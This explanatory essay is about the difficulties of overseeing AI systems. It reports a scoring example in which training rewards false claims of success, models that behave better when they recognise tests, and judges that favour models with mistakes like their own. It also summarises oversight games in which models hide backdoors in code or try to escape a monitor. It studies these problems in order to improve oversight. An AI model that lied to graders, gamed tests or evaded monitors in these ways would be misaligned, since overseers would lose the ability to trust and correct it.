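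An overseer could impose a tradeoff on a system by rationing something. For example, if she let a system that reviews 500 contracts refer only five to a lawyer, its choice would show which five it ranked highest. But she would have to train it to value the referrals. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that a program made to care about its own resources would have the same conflicts of interest that the law of agency tries to solve.

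Penalties have a similar difficulty, because an AI system doesn't necessarily care about money or its career. The closest equivalent is a low score in training. Suppose a system scores 0 for admitting that it couldn't finish a task, 1 for a false claim of success that the grader believes, and −2 for one that the grader catches. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims, lying scores 1 − 3*d* on average. Training will therefore encourage lies if the grader catches fewer than a third of them.

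Training an AI on graded work resembles auditing, but it does more than deter. It also changes how the system behaves, even on work that nobody grades. This change helps if the system has learned to be honest and does harm if it has learned to satisfy graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an impression, not a measurement, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user intended.

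A system's developer does have money and a reputation to lose. Copies of a model also share a reputation, so one exposed lie can count against all of them, whereas a lobbyist's lie mainly discredits the lobbyist. A government could therefore discourage lies by penalising developers, though a developer can only correct lies that somebody detects. Kolt also argues that AI systems often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and no penalty will deter a system from a mistake it doesn't recognise.

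### Known preferences and verification

Legislators know roughly what the Sierra Club wants because it has campaigned for the same things for decades. Developers know what they rewarded in training, but the AI system may have learned to pursue something else. Similarly, an overseer who gives two debaters opposed rewards does not know what either has learned to want.

An overseer can't rely on asking a system what it would do. *Stated values, revealed habits* criticises tests that ask a model for its preferences in an obviously ethical set-up, because the answers may not predict how the model behaves when a dilemma comes up during complicated work. For example, a model might say that it would never break into a stranger's computer, but still do so when that was the quickest way to finish a long task.

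Verification carries over best to more capable AI, at least where a test can show whether the work is correct. In August 2026 Anthropic described using Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, each of which tries to fix one measurable fault, such as deception, in a small AI model. Each researcher searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the small model for about 30 minutes and checks the result against safety benchmarks, then repeats this many times. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. On tasks that are hard to supervise, human judges can miss errors.

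A benchmark verifies only what it measures, though, and a system that makes many attempts to raise its score has many chances to find what the benchmark misses. Benchmarks also do little to help verify claims about distant consequences or claims for which people have no agreed standard.

### Copying, rerunning and looking inside

An overseer can return software to an earlier state and run it again, as in Guan and colleagues' protocol. This lets the overseer give an AI system the same case with one detail changed. Congress could not return Boeing's engineers to 2016 to run that test on them.

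Copies make such comparisons precise. If a bank wants to know whether an AI system treats loan applicants differently based on where they live, it can submit the same application 1,000 times, with one address in half the copies and another in the rest. If the system approves 60 per cent with one address and 50 per cent with the other, the difference is about three times what chance would typically produce, and only the address can explain it. An inspector of human loan officers would have to compare different applicants, who may also differ in other ways.

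Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with an activation oracle, a second language model trained to answer questions about that activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a problem that Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues found with these oracles. They built oracles from models fixated on Italian food or on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own base model's fixation but caught the other one. An overseer who builds her inspection tool from the model she distrusts may therefore miss flaws that the tool and the model share. Starting from a different model would be safer, if she has one she can trust.

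### Systems that recognise tests

Rerunning a case is informative only if the system behaves as it would in real work. If a newer model misbehaves less often in tests than an older one did, the lower rate alone doesn't establish whether the newer model is safer or behaved well because it recognised the tests.

For example, suppose a model breaks its rules in 20 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, it will break its rules in 10 per cent of all tests. If a later version recognises 90 per cent of tests, it will break its rules in only 2 per cent of all tests. The measured rate of rule-breaking would fall to a fifth of what it was, although the later version would be just as dangerous in real use.

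In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advises readers to consider that absence alongside other evidence, including findings on the model's awareness of being tested. The same caution applies to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues used the UK AI Security Institute's methods to test whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. Human agents also behave better when they see an audit coming, but an official usually has to be told about it or notice the auditors, while an AI system may infer it from small details of the task.

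### Volume and speed

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) models what happens when an AI system writes software faster than people can review it. Each change relies on several pieces of background information, such as which team owns certain data, some of which will be out of date. If each change uses five pieces and each piece has a 5 per cent chance of being out of date, about 23 per cent of changes rely on at least one outdated piece.

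Suppose reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80 per cent of the affected ones they read. If the system makes 100 changes a week, between four and five affected changes go undetected. If it makes 1,000, the reviewers read only a tenth of them, and about 208 affected changes go undetected. A tenfold increase in output therefore produces a 46-fold increase in undetected changes. Not all of these will be wrong, since outdated information is sometimes harmless.

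A more capable system would still have this problem, because it can't infer from the code that somebody reversed a decision last week. Gholinejad recommends checking every change automatically and regularly checking the background information itself. He has built a tool that does this, but reports no measurement of its effect.

An AI's work can be hard to check because of its complexity as well as its volume. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* raises the possibility that models could produce millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. AI systems can also create further agents to help them, as Kolt notes, so an overseer may not know which system did the work.

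With many identical copies, the overseer has the advantage that a flaw that appears in every copy's ordinary work is as easy to find by sampling as the thin gravel on the Javanese roads. But if a flaw appears only in rare circumstances, every copy may fail at once when those circumstances arise.

### Cheap replication and shared mistakes

AI also weakens the main objection to replication, which is its cost. In the earlier example, redoing a $100,000 task that had a one-in-twenty chance of a serious mistake was worthwhile only if the mistake would cost more than $2 million. If a second AI system can redo the task for $1,000 and catches every mistake, the threshold falls to $20,000, and an overseer could afford to have almost everything done twice.

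But two systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. They will agree on 82 per cent, and only 1.2 per cent of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If they instead agree on 94 per cent, both must be wrong on 7 per cent of the questions. Then 7.4 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong, which is not much better than the 10 per cent error rate of one system alone.

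A standard way to measure this overlap is to divide the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means complete overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined the measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

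One study compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions, grouping models of similar accuracy and comparing each with models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this. An overseer who uses one of the two most capable systems to check the other may therefore be relying on two that tend to make the same mistakes.

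Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, passed 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51 per cent. Using a judge from another company doesn't remove the bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

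The study covers models that are now old, and it measures overlap on multiple-choice questions, not on long pieces of work. It shows that similarity correlates with favourable marks, but it does not establish that one causes the other.

Shared mistakes make cheap replication less valuable, but not worthless. In the example of two systems that agree on 94 per cent of questions, the second exposes three in ten of the first's mistakes. At that rate, a $1,000 replication is worth paying for if a mistake would cost more than about $67,000, still far below $2 million. The overseer would be wrong to treat agreement as proof. She can test pairs of systems on questions whose answers she knows and choose a pair that makes different mistakes, though she can't be sure that their mistakes will also differ on questions nobody can answer.

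### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight deteriorates as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from evading oversight:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
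- **Debate:** A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer. The judge is the Guard.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model narrates what happens.

They scored each model in each role with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

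1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

Sides with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then fitted a line for each game and role to see how much general ability helped.

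In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, though mainly because more capable models wrote backdoors that worked, rather than because they hid them better.

From these lines, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. Debate's higher figure is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas players who act at random in the other games almost never win.

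The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so intermediate steps help only if the game favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and general ability helps both sides equally. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, the Guard wins half the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. But if equally able players are evenly matched, a single 400-point step succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed only 6 per cent of the time.

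Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are much simpler than real oversight. They told the models to deceive, and the hidden faults in the programs were often obvious to people. They also calculated the success of nested oversight from results on single steps instead of testing whole chains. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real systems. The differences between games are more informative because they suggest that an overseer should look for tasks in which greater ability helps her more than it helps the system she is checking.

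Even a high success rate may not be enough if the overseer has to succeed repeatedly. If each occasion carries a 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after 69 occasions.

### Whether AI can judge research

Nested oversight needs AI systems that can judge work for which there is no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this ability on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals and includes only judgements in which a researcher expressed strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

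The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so even the best result could be luck. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents but scored close to chance here, so their skill at those tests doesn't seem to have given them these researchers' judgement.

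The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the researchers whose scores became the standard could confer before settling on them. A reader of *TASTE* also doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More seriously, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before conferring, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time.

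*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a similarly named test, TASTE-BENCH, that uses outcomes instead of opinions. A model chooses between two directions partway through a long task, and what happened later determines which choice counts as better. The paper also cites earlier findings that people's and models' judgements of ideas often reverse once the ideas are tried. A model trained on the recorded outcomes made better choices on new tasks, and its advice raised another model's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent. So AI systems can learn this kind of judgement when results arrive soon enough to train on, but research on risks from future AI systems may not produce such results until those systems exist.

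### Choosing aims and delegating means

One response to all these difficulties is to let AI systems decide how to do the work, while people keep authority over what it is for and what counts as acceptable. Thomas Christiano proposed a similar division between citizens and experts. Gholinejad applies it to software: people would approve the decisions and agreements that govern a project, and machines would check each change against them. People could still read these documents carefully because they are short and change much less often than the code.

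He also argues that greater ability doesn't confer authority. An AI system might predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer, but the project's owners are responsible for the costs, risks and obligations that the decision trades off. This argument doesn't require people to be better than the AI at choosing. A patient may decide whether to have an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it, partly because the patient has to live with the result.

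The objection is that choosing a standard also takes knowledge. In Paul Christiano's scenario, police forces reduce the number of complaints and create a false sense of security. If a city council asked an AI system to reduce reported burglaries, the system might do so by making burglaries more tedious to report. The council could survey residents instead, but only if somebody on its side knew that the number of reports can differ from the number of burglaries. A more capable system would probably meet the standard in ways no councillor had thought of.

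People's aims also depend on what is possible. A council can't sensibly decide how much privacy to give up for safety without knowing how much safety it would get, and it may have to ask the system. The system could then influence the council's aim through the options it describes, as Niskanen's agencies did with their budget offers.

People still need much less expertise to keep authority over aims than to do the work. A few standards can govern millions of decisions, so people can spend months on each standard, consult outsiders and use rival AI systems to look for ways to cheat. Residents also know things about their own priorities that no expert can tell them. A council that finds its burglary figures were misleading can usually choose a better measure the following year, but a bad standard for training an AI system would be much harder to correct if that system had already trained its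 successors.
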